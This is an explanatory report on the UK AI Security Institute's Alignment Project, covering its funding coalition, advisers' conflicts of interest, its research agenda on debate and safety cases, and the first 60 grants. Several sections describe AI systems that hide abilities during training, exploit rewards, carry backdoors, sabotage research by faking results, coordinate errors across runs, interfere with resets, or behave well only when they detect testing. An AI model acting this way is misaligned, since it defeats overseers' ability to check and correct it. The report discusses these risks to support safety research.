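In its answers to applicants, AISI says this licence goes to "the Alignment Project", but the contract gives it only to DSIT. Coalition membership therefore doesn't automatically give a company such as Anthropic a right to the results, although DSIT could grant it one. More importantly, the British government can release the results itself if a recipient does not, which makes it harder for one organisation to keep a useful safety technique to itself.

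The contract does not require researchers to publish, however. They must send AISI a final report, and they can use the grant to pay for publishing and publicising their results. AISI also asked applicants how they would share their findings and considered their answers when judging whether a proposal was useful in practice.

Two people at AISI's webinar for applicants asked whether they would need approval before publishing. AISI replied that this would depend on the project and the funder, and that investors might have concerns about commercial or sensitive information. It advised applicants to settle the question with their funder first.

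This flexibility has a reasonable purpose, since some research on how AI systems evade their overseers could help someone build a system that does so, and a company may need to protect a product. But other funders benefit from a project mainly when they can read and use the results. If an investor keeps a technique private, it may still earn a return, but the rest of the coalition gets little or nothing. A shared rule, such as publication by default with exceptions for dangerous findings, would have given each funder more reason to pay for work that another had chosen.

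### Advisers and conflicts of interest

The project began with seven expert advisers. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, Andrea Lincoln is a computer scientist at Boston University, and Marcelo Mattar works on psychology and neural science at New York University. Buck Shlegeris runs the non-profit Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

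The AI Security Institute said the board's job was to guide the project's "direction and research focus". Schmidt Sciences similarly described the role as guiding the project's strategy and vision. The application rules give board members no vote on individual proposals, but they could still affect who won funding, because the priorities they shape influence which proposals look relevant. Goldwasser and Lincoln, for example, both publicly favoured work that aims for provable guarantees of alignment.

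Several advisers had ties to organisations with an interest in the outcome. Kolter sat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI became a funder in 2026. Schmidt Sciences had funded both Kolter's and Bengio's research. Bengio had founded an AI safety organisation, LawZero, and Shlegeris was running another. The eligibility rules did not bar advisers' organisations from applying. Barring them could have excluded some of the strongest research groups, since alignment is a small field and the best-qualified advisers often work for those groups. But clear rules on conflicts of interest matter more when advisers' organisations can apply.

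The published rules on conflicts of interest give little detail. AISI promised to consider conflicts from the first review onwards but did not explain what would count as one or when a reviewer would have to step aside. DSIT's contract requires recipients to avoid conflicts and to have procedures for managing them, but this requirement does not cover the people awarding the money.

No published rule covers funders' conflicts of interest, so applicants could not tell whether a company would have to stand aside from reviewing a proposal in which it had a stake. For example, if a researcher proposed to look for a serious flaw in the way Anthropic trains its models, Anthropic could, as a member of the coalition, review the proposal and score it by its own criteria. It might be the best-informed reviewer available, but it would also have a commercial interest in the result. There is no evidence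 that Anthropic or any other funder misused this position.

### A shared call with separate budgets

These arrangements are much closer to coordinated funding than to a pooled fund. The funders shared a call for proposals, a portal and a panel, but each could apply its own criteria and issue its own contract. The recommended project length also varied by funder.

Canada's contribution is the clearest evidence that the funders did not pool their money, because CIFAR reserved it for Canadians and funded four projects under its own research programme. Brooks reported that each project would receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second. The first year therefore costs C$660,000. Extending two projects would bring the total to C$990,000, and extending all four would bring it to C$1.32 million, more than Canada had promised.

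CIFAR's programme already had C$27 million when Canada joined the Alignment Project. CIFAR counts the four projects as part of that programme, so the C$1 million probably came from the same budget. Joining may have led Canada to do more alignment research, because alignment had been only a small part of the programme, but it probably didn't increase Canada's total spending on AI safety.

Britain placed fewer restrictions on its own money. DSIT's contract allows payment in foreign currencies, and the call had no nationality rule. AISI could fund good Canadian proposals that Canada could not afford, much as EU money fills gaps in a mixed-mode call, although AISI did not promise to do so.

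Some descriptions make the project sound more unified. AISI wrote of a single £15 million fund, and the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) called the project "a funding consortium" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. Some partners may have given AISI money to spend. But OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helped administer OpenAI's $7.5 million grant in 2026. This arrangement is easier to explain if funders kept separate accounts.

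Under this arrangement, applicants filled in one form instead of approaching several funders, and AISI's researchers could help improve a proposal whoever paid for it. Funders could join without changing their own rules on companies or foreign recipients. But the coalition could not direct all its money to the best proposals.

### Governments that stayed out

Britain and Canada were the only national governments in the coalition at its launch. The other eight members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, did not join then, though Australia did in 2026. China, which did not belong to the network, was also absent at the launch.

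The launch announcements do not explain these absences. Cost was probably not the main obstacle for the richer countries, since Canada became a founding partner with C$1 million. Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, so the United States was not openly opposed to this kind of research.

The project gave governments little financial reason to join. None of the founding funders announced that its contribution depended on anyone else's, so the fund could go ahead without the countries that had not contributed, and researchers in those countries could still apply. AISI's eligibility rules specifically included American universities that could receive federal research grants and European ones that could apply to the European Research Council, so a university in Boston or Paris could win British money even though its government had contributed nothing.

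## The research agenda of the first call

AISI published the Alignment Project's research agenda on 1 August 2025, two days after the launch, which left applicants just under six weeks to write an expression of interest based on it. The agenda appeared on the project's website and as twelve posts on the Alignment Forum, one introducing the fund and eleven on research areas. Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, explained that AISI had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought other AI safety researchers underrated.

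In practice, this meant a lot of mathematics, which suits a joint fund because no single company has much reason to pay for it.

### Two goals and eleven areas

The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund: to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. Research on stopping a system that does try has its own area, AI control. Buck Shlegeris, one of the project's advisers, co-wrote the post on it.

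AISI organised the agenda by discipline so that a mathematician or psychologist new to alignment could go straight to familiar questions. The areas run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training and elicitation, and AI control. The agenda covers some areas in much more detail than others, which AISI said mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, not what mattered most.

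Complexity theorists study how much computing power a problem requires. Their tools may help with oversight because a human overseer is likely to be much weaker than the AI system. The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* covers when a weak supervisor can get correct answers from a stronger system, and when this is provably impossible.

Several questions on that list also belong to neighbouring disciplines:

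- **Cryptography:** Can anyone detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, before the trigger appears? Cryptographers already study what an observer with limited computing power can and cannot tell apart.
- **Game theory:** Can a training game make honesty the winning strategy when both players have limited computing power? Game theorists work out what players will do when each one's best move depends on the other's.
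- **Probability:** If an AI system supports a claim with ten pieces of evidence, how can an overseer tell whether they all come from one source? Probability theory gives "independent" an exact meaning and shows how much less confidence overlapping evidence deserves.
- **Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model:** When can researchers trust a partial picture? Their tools may reveal the overall plan of a computation while leaving its parts unexplained.

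The first of the more empirical areas is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The Alignment Project's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* is about when researchers can prove that a system cannot hide its abilities during training or exploit its reward, as the CoastRunners boat did. The field already has a mathematical account of how rewards shape behaviour.

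The Alignment Project's *Cognitive Science* asks cognitive scientists, who know a lot about how people misjudge things, how to collect human ratings of AI output without training the raters' biases into the model. The project's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for tests that turn a vague worry, such as deception, into a scored task, so that researchers can compare methods. Post-training refines a model's behaviour after its initial training. The project's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* asks whether developers can train a model to be consistent with itself instead of training it on human ratings, which would help where nobody can rate the answers.

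### Debate before a weaker judge

Many of the agenda's questions are about scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people can't reliably tell which behaviour is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system look for the mistakes. Their game works like this:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
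2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because if a better argument existed, one of the debaters would have had a reason to make it.

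The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that experiments would have to determine whether this holds in a given setting. In their first experiment, two agents showed a simple image classifier a few pixels of a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

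They also proved a theorem about an idealised version, in which a program, H, replaces the human judge. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every reply y".

| Statements before H decides | When the answer is yes | Problems that H can settle |
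|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P: problems H can solve alone |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions H can check |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: problems where H can check a solution after hearing the best objection |
| A number that grows polynomially with q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

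Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can catch a false claim. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

| Range Alice must split | Her claims for the two halves | True numbers | Half Bob picks |
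|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge has checked four sums and one number without counting any primes. For the numbers up to a billion, 30 splits would be enough.

Bob has the harder job, because he must know which half is false. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes twice as long each time the upper limit of the range grows by two binary digits, so it soon becomes impractical. They avoided this difficulty by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and described their complexity results as "analogies only".

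### Arguments too long to check

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can take advantage of this. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Irving described how researchers discovered the problem. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the background. She fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A liar could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that it was wrong somewhere, and the liar would reply that anyone who really knew of a mistake could point to it.

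Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In a mathematical version, the debaters Alice and Bob are given a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows them that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. One of these ten statements is false. Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and much of the world's encryption relies on this being too hard.

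*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For example, a system that wrote a large program would have to document how and why every piece works, and much of debate's appeal was that it made this unnecessary.

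### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the mistake, only to say how likely each statement is to be true. Alice is now the "prover" and Bob the "estimator":

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether his probability is too high, too low or about right.
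3. She breaks the claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the one he gave, Alice wins the difference if she got the direction right and loses it if she got it wrong.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true, and Alice wins or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

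Bob's gains are Alice's losses, and the stakes rise every round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first probability.

In the 600-digit example, Bob knows that the number is not prime, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of zero. He has no idea which of her ten ranges contains the factor, so he gives each "no factor here" statement a probability of 90%. These numbers are consistent, because each statement is probably true even though all ten cannot be. Suppose, to keep the example short, that the judge can check whichever range Alice picks. If she doesn't know where the factor is either, she can pick a range at random and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range is empty and she wins 0.1. One time in ten it contains the factor and she loses 0.9. On average she gets:

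0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice does no better by saying that 90% is too high. If she knew which range contained the factor, she could pick that range, say "too high" and win 0.9. She therefore gains only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect, and an argument that confuses them both doesn't help her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that suitable probabilities exist in general. Their proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely, then adjusts his probabilities whenever a test available to Alice can distinguish them from the truth. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so the final Bob needs limited computing power. However, each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so a developer would still have to find a good Bob through training.

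### What the theorem assumes

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims cannot greatly affect the conclusion. The symbol ρ measures this stability. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

If eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, overturning two of the eight would leave six on each side and remove the majority. If someone picks those two at random, each positive study has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to fail. This is the worst case, so ρ is 4. A proof with twelve steps fails if any step is wrong. If it has one mistake, which is equally likely to be in any step, each step has only a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong, so ρ is 12. The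 protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on several pieces of evidence better than a chain of reasoning.

If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, Bob can defeat it, and the developer loses a correct answer. But an unstable argument does not help her win with a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

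The safety result holds only if Bob can use whatever abilities Alice has, as he could if both were copies of one model. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

Bob may need a very large amount of computing power. In the theorem, the limit on his computing power includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. With two claims the factor is 64. With twelve, one for each drug study, it is about 69 billion. An argument with a lot of independent evidence is more stable, but Bob needs much more computing power to assess it if Alice presents all the evidence at once. In its agenda, AISI asked whether anyone could reduce this requirement or prove that it was unavoidable.

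Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that if training gets close enough to equilibrium, a state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. To guarantee 95%, ε has to be 1%. With ρ at 4 and arguments five levels deep, the theorem then allows the assumptions about Alice to fail on at most ε/ρ⁶ of the questions, or about one in 400,000. Training might work well under looser conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

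The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version. In its agenda, AISI had relied on the first version but had also asked whether there was a better definition of stability. At least two of the three researchers acknowledge support only from other funders.

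### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI used one to decide which research it needed. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk given that April, describes how the team splits a broad claim about safety into smaller problems that different people can work on at the same time. The gaps in the argument then become research questions.

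Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, applied this to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They were concerned that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. In their scenario, the system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and does what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Their argument has four main claims:

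| Claim | Evidence it would need | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Proof that good strategies exist, and signs that training has found them | A way to detect a system that deliberately avoids strategies it does not want training to reinforce |
| A system that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors | A theorem such as the one for prover-estimator debate | Evidence that arguments are stable and that human judges make few systematic errors |
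| The error rate stays low once the system is in use | Continued training on its everyday work | Proof that the company has set this up properly |
| A small share of errors cannot cause a disaster | A count of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Assurance that the system cannot coordinate its errors between runs |

Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run then has two bad actions, well below that threshold. Over 1,000 runs, however, the same error rate allows 2,000 bad actions, and a system that could plan across runs might concentrate 20 of them in a single run. The company resets the data centre to prevent this, although Buhl and colleagues recognise that the system might interfere with the reset.

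The argument does not work where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Even for the research assistant, Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument was "not strong with current techniques". They don't yet know how to rule out a system holding back during training, which they call a major gap. The prover-estimator theorem would support only one part of one claim, so even a perfect proof would leave most of the safety case unfinished.

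### Predicting what a model will do on new inputs

Learning theory is relevant to several of these gaps. It is the mathematical study of what a system learns from its training data, including how it will behave on inputs not in that data.

Suppose the training examples teach a model to answer 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and 3 with 3. The rules y = x and y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both fit these examples exactly, but for the input 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. More examples would rule out the second rule, but infinitely many others would still fit. A model's design and training method make it more likely to learn some rules than others, and researchers call this tendency its inductive bias.

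As with those two rules, the training data can fail to distinguish an aligned model, which follows instructions everywhere, from a deceptive one, which follows them only during training. Models can also fail without deception. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022, had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems.

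A useful theory would let a developer predict such failures from the data and training settings, before paying for the training. The Alignment Project's *Learning Theory* describes most current explanations as "post-hoc stories". One of its examples is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B often fails to infer that B is A. Researchers found this by testing models, and no theory had predicted it.

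One question on the agenda is whether a few measurements could describe a training run with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution a model has reached. If it changed in a recognisable way before a model became less honest, developers could watch for the change and intervene. Another question is how quickly further training undoes a model's safety training, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on the rate.

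Results like these would support two claims in the safety case. A test of whether training has converged would support the claim that the system plays the debate game well, and a limit on forgetting would support the claim that errors stay rare once the system is in use.

Rare errors still matter if they are severe. A medical system that is wrong once in 10,000 answers will make about 100 mistakes in a million. These could all be typing errors in discharge notes, or one could be a recommendation for 100 times the right dose. One question in the agenda is whether theory can limit the harm a mistake might do, as well as the number of mistakes. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the team's own research agenda, explains that standard learning theory is not enough because it treats failures as random, while an advanced system might be able to choose when to fail.

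### Will theory reach real models in time?

Some researchers doubt that proofs can establish much about a problem as loosely defined as alignment. Much in AISI's own work supports this doubt. The debate theorem describes ideal players, but developers train real ones by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments and may never reach the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that it would, from much simpler games. They also warn that good research often depends on intuitions about the subject that are hard to defend step by step.

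Time is also short. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was most likely two to three years away, and a corrected version of the debate theorem took 13 months to appear.

Irving, who helped to write the agenda, the debate papers and the safety case, had by then left AISI and co-founded a new research organisation. He accepted that decades of machine learning had taught AI companies to trust experiments. But their evidence comes from models whose work people can still mostly check, and he expects models to behave differently once people can no longer do so. Some experiments are also not possible yet. Researchers can describe a debate with hundreds of turns in a mathematical model, but they cannot test one with current AI models, which he said can argue back and forth for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply.

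He gave two reasons why theory might move quickly. The first is that few people have tried, so some useful results may need only fairly simple mathematics. He thought six months or a year could be enough for progress on some questions. The second is that AI systems can do much of the work, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. On the AI Security Institute's page for the project, the adviser Andrea Lincoln makes a separate case for proofs, arguing that a solution has to survive optimisation pressure, the push in training towards anything that earns a reward.

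Irving's argument is convincing on why experiments with today's models are not enough, but less so on speed. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe a real model, and the error in the debate paper was in a definition. Irving expects people to do much of the work of finding good definitions, at least at first. He also said, a year after co-writing a paper on avoiding the obfuscated arguments problem, that the problem still has no good solution.

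The history of debate supports using theory and experiments together. Irving and colleagues began with a theorem, Barnes's volunteers exposed a weakness that its assumptions had ruled out, and researchers then tried to repair it with further theorems. By 2025 the experiments had fallen behind the theory. Buhl and colleagues noted that most had used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates with few levels of argument. Debate had helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage. A team at Arcadia Alignment, with Pfau as a mentor, has since begun experiments to connect the theory of debate with practical alignment work.

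## The first round: from 800 applications to 60 projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries by the deadline of 10 September 2025, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals, and in February 2026 the coalition announced 60 grants. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

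| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | – | – |
| Shortlist | 101 | About 12.6% | About 12.6% |
| Grants | 60 | 59% | About 7.5% |

About one applicant in 13 won a grant, slightly better odds than in AISI's Systemic Safety Grants, where it was about one in 15.

### The first cut

If exactly 800 teams applied, 699 failed at the first stage and 41 at the second, so the first stage accounted for 94% of the rejections. Because the research sponsors drew up the shortlist, they had more power than their exclusion from the final panel suggests.

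AISI's timetable gave sponsors five working days to read 800 applications, or 160 a day. At up to 1,200 words each, the applications could run to nearly a million words. If 20 sponsors shared the work, each had eight applications a day. That is manageable for someone reading about their own subject, but harder here because the call had deliberately invited ideas from fields that few alignment researchers know well.

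The UK AI Security Institute's guidance explains the five criteria. A relevant proposal defined its problem well and filled a gap in the research agenda. A feasible one had a realistic plan for its time and budget, and an innovative one had to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". An actionable project needed tangible results and a way for others to use them. Reviewers also checked that the team had the right experience and had asked for a reasonable amount of money.

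A proposal had to meet all five criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a vague plan, as it can under a points system. Innovation and feasibility are hard to combine, because nobody can be sure how long a really new method will take or whether it will work. The rule probably removed weak proposals effectively, but it may also have removed some long shots. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants it would shortlist ideas by how likely they were to win funding later, which also favours safe choices.

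The sponsors worked with each shortlisted team on its "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI systems. The other 700 or so applicants got no individual feedback. AISI told them they could revise their ideas for a later round, but none has opened so far.

### A £13–17 million gap

After this review, AISI had more good proposals than it could pay for. On 27 November 2025, eight days after its deadline for decisions, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, appealed for funders on the social network Bluesky. He wrote that about 100 proposals were "very promising" and that the project was £13–17 million short (Irving, 2025).

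Funders who answered this appeal had better reason to think their money would make a difference than the founding funders had in July, because reviewers had already read the proposals and some would go unfunded if nobody else paid. But each funder could still wait for the others. Irving's post did not make any contribution conditional on another, so a foundation that wanted the research done could hope that a company would fund it.

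By February 2026, several funders had added £12 million, bringing the total to over £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The other new funders were Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The announcements don't include the amounts these five gave, so the remaining £6.4 million could have come mostly from one of them, or partly from existing members who increased their support.

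The new money fell just short of the bottom of Irving's range for the funding gap, £13–17 million, so it is odd that 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals got nothing. The fund already had about £15 million, so his range implies that the 100 promising proposals would have cost £28–32 million in total, or about £300,000 each. At that price, £27 million should have paid for 84 to 96 of them, and 60 would have cost only £17–19 million.

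The difference may have arisen because the winning projects were more expensive than the average proposal, or because the panel rejected some that the sponsors liked. Part of the £27 million may also not have been grants. AWS cloud credits, worth up to £5 million, would explain a good part of the difference, as would investments in companies. The UK government's website for the project gives only a total of over £27 million "awarded to over 60 projects".

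If all of that was grant money, the average grant was £450,000. If it included £5 million in credits, the average was about £367,000. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and Canada's were near the bottom of that range. Each of its four projects receives C$165,000 (about £90,000) for a year, a fifth of the £450,000 average.

### Money from AI companies

When OpenAI joined, four of the fund's backers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, through AWS) were companies that develop or sell AI models. They would benefit from better safety methods but could be harmed by research showing that their current methods do not work.

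OpenAI said that its grant did not "influence the existing process" and would only increase the number of vetted projects that could go ahead. This is consistent with the fund's rules, which allowed but did not require each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. The announcements include no similar statement from the other companies.

The timing supports OpenAI's account. Researchers wrote their proposals in September and October, months before OpenAI became a backer, so they had no reason to avoid topics OpenAI might dislike. AISI had also identified the 100 promising proposals by November. OpenAI could still have affected which of them became the final 60, and neither it nor AISI has explained who decided which projects OpenAI's money would fund. Anthropic and AWS, by contrast, were listed as funders from the first day, so applicants knew that either company might read their proposals.

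A company can also have influence without a vote. At the average grant, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. People who run a fund may hesitate to upset a backer that provides a fifth of its money, especially if they hope to run another round. There is no evidence that this happened here.

OpenAI also argued that companies are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore conceptual ideas that do not fit any company's plans. Funding that independent work is a sensible use of £5.6 million, and it matches an agenda that AISI had written before OpenAI joined. But if this became the general division of labour, with outsiders mostly doing theory, the companies would remain the main judges of their own models.

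### Some of the winners

The funders and universities have described several projects in some detail. Besides the three in AISI's announcement, Brooks describes Canada's four, the ELLIS Institute (2026) describes one in Germany, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two in California.

| Lead researchers | Host and country | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Non-profit, Canada | An AI system that judges claims without pursuing goals |
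| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Yale and MIT, US | Incentives and rules for AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford, US | Training methods with more predictable results |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford, US | A mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford, US | The data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
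| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Germany | Models that can tell when someone is testing them |
| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto, Canada | Provable guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| Linglong Kong | University of Alberta, Canada | Whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety measure |
| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto, Canada | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning |
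| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta, Canada | The frequency of very rare failures |

AISI chose its three projects to show the range of the portfolio, and CIFAR publicised all of its own, so these ten are not a random sample of the 60 and probably make Canada look more important than it is. Still, eight of the ten rely mainly on mathematics, statistics, economics or physics, so the selection kept the agenda's theoretical emphasis. Nine of the ten are at universities or research institutes. Stanford has three, or 5% of all the grants.

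Canada's four projects show what other disciplines can offer. Jiang's project deals with failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them. If a model passes all of 10,000 random tests, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A system that answers 100 million questions a day could therefore still fail up to about 30,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to 30 would take ten million tests without a failure. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which language model testers seldom use.

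Kahn's project addresses a different weakness of AI research. Nobody knows the true structure behind internet text, so researchers can't check how much of that structure a model has learned. In a simulation of particle collisions, physicists set the underlying quantities themselves and can compare them with what the model learns. Researchers don't yet know how much a model's behaviour on collision data reveals about its behaviour on human language.

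LawZero is also in Canada, but it is not one of the four projects that CIFAR is funding, so another member of the coalition must be funding it. Mixed-mode funds are designed to fill gaps in this way, but here it happened without a rule requiring it.

LawZero's award also raises a conflict of interest that the published rules did not settle, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the Alignment Project's advisers. The UK AI Security Institute listed LawZero first among its featured projects and named Bengio as its founder, but did not mention that he was an adviser or explain how the selection board had handled the conflict. Advisers had no vote on proposals, and LawZero might well have won even if he had not been one. Still, the institute could easily have added a sentence saying that he had taken no part in the selection.

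The German grant shows that AISI was flexible about its timetable. It had recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but DSIT is paying for two years of work by five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which undermines most safety testing. The researchers are studying this problem and plan to publish ways to measure and reduce this awareness, along with the data and code.

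### LawZero's Scientist AI

An ordinary language model learns to continue text that people have written. If thousands of web pages repeat a false claim, the model learns to repeat it. It can also learn to flatter or mislead, since people do both in writing.

LawZero is building a system, Scientist AI, that is meant to treat text as evidence instead of imitating it. One part of the system tracks where a statement came from and how far to trust it. Suppose an advertisement claims that a supplement cures colds. An ordinary model learns the sentence as written. Scientist AI is meant to learn only that a seller made the claim, which is true whether or not the supplement works. LawZero calls this "contextualization".

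A second part of the project concerns reasoning. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. The design resembles the debate methods in AISI's agenda, but LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The aim is for it to assess hypotheses without having any goal that deception could serve.

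Both ideas may be difficult to carry out. Ordinary language makes reasoning visible only if the words mean the same to the two components as they do to a human reader. If training rewards the first component for getting hypotheses past the second, the two could gradually come to use words in ways that are effective between them but mislead people. Developers would also need a test for agency that works even when the system can give reassuring answers.

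The case that the work needed this grant is weaker for LawZero than for most projects. Bengio already had a Canadian grant for a related project, and Schmidt Sciences had supported his research. A well-known founder can usually find other backers, although the grant may have let LawZero move faster.

### Bergemann and Morris on incentives

Before the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant, the UK AI Security Institute had cited their work in its research agenda. The institute asked researchers to treat alignment as a game between a person and an AI agent with unknown abilities, and cited a 2005 paper by the pair on designing rules that still work when the designer knows little about the players. The fund was meant to recruit researchers in this way, though Bergemann and Morris may have turned to AI anyway.

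Their field is mechanism design. An auctioneer doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder and can't simply ask, because bidders gain by understating it. A well-designed auction makes honesty the best strategy. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) applies this approach to AI systems, where the designer knows neither a system's preferences nor its capabilities. Unlike a bidder, the system also acts for itself, so it could disobey its instructions whether it had reported honestly or lied.

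Their main assumption is that an AI system can hide an ability but cannot fake one. A chess program, for example, can play below its strength but not above it. From this they proved that a designer loses nothing by considering only schemes in which the system's best choice is to report truthfully and then do as it is told. They also worked out which behaviour such schemes can produce. Roughly, there must be no ring of system types in which each type could imitate the next and the types would gain in total if each took the next one's assigned role.

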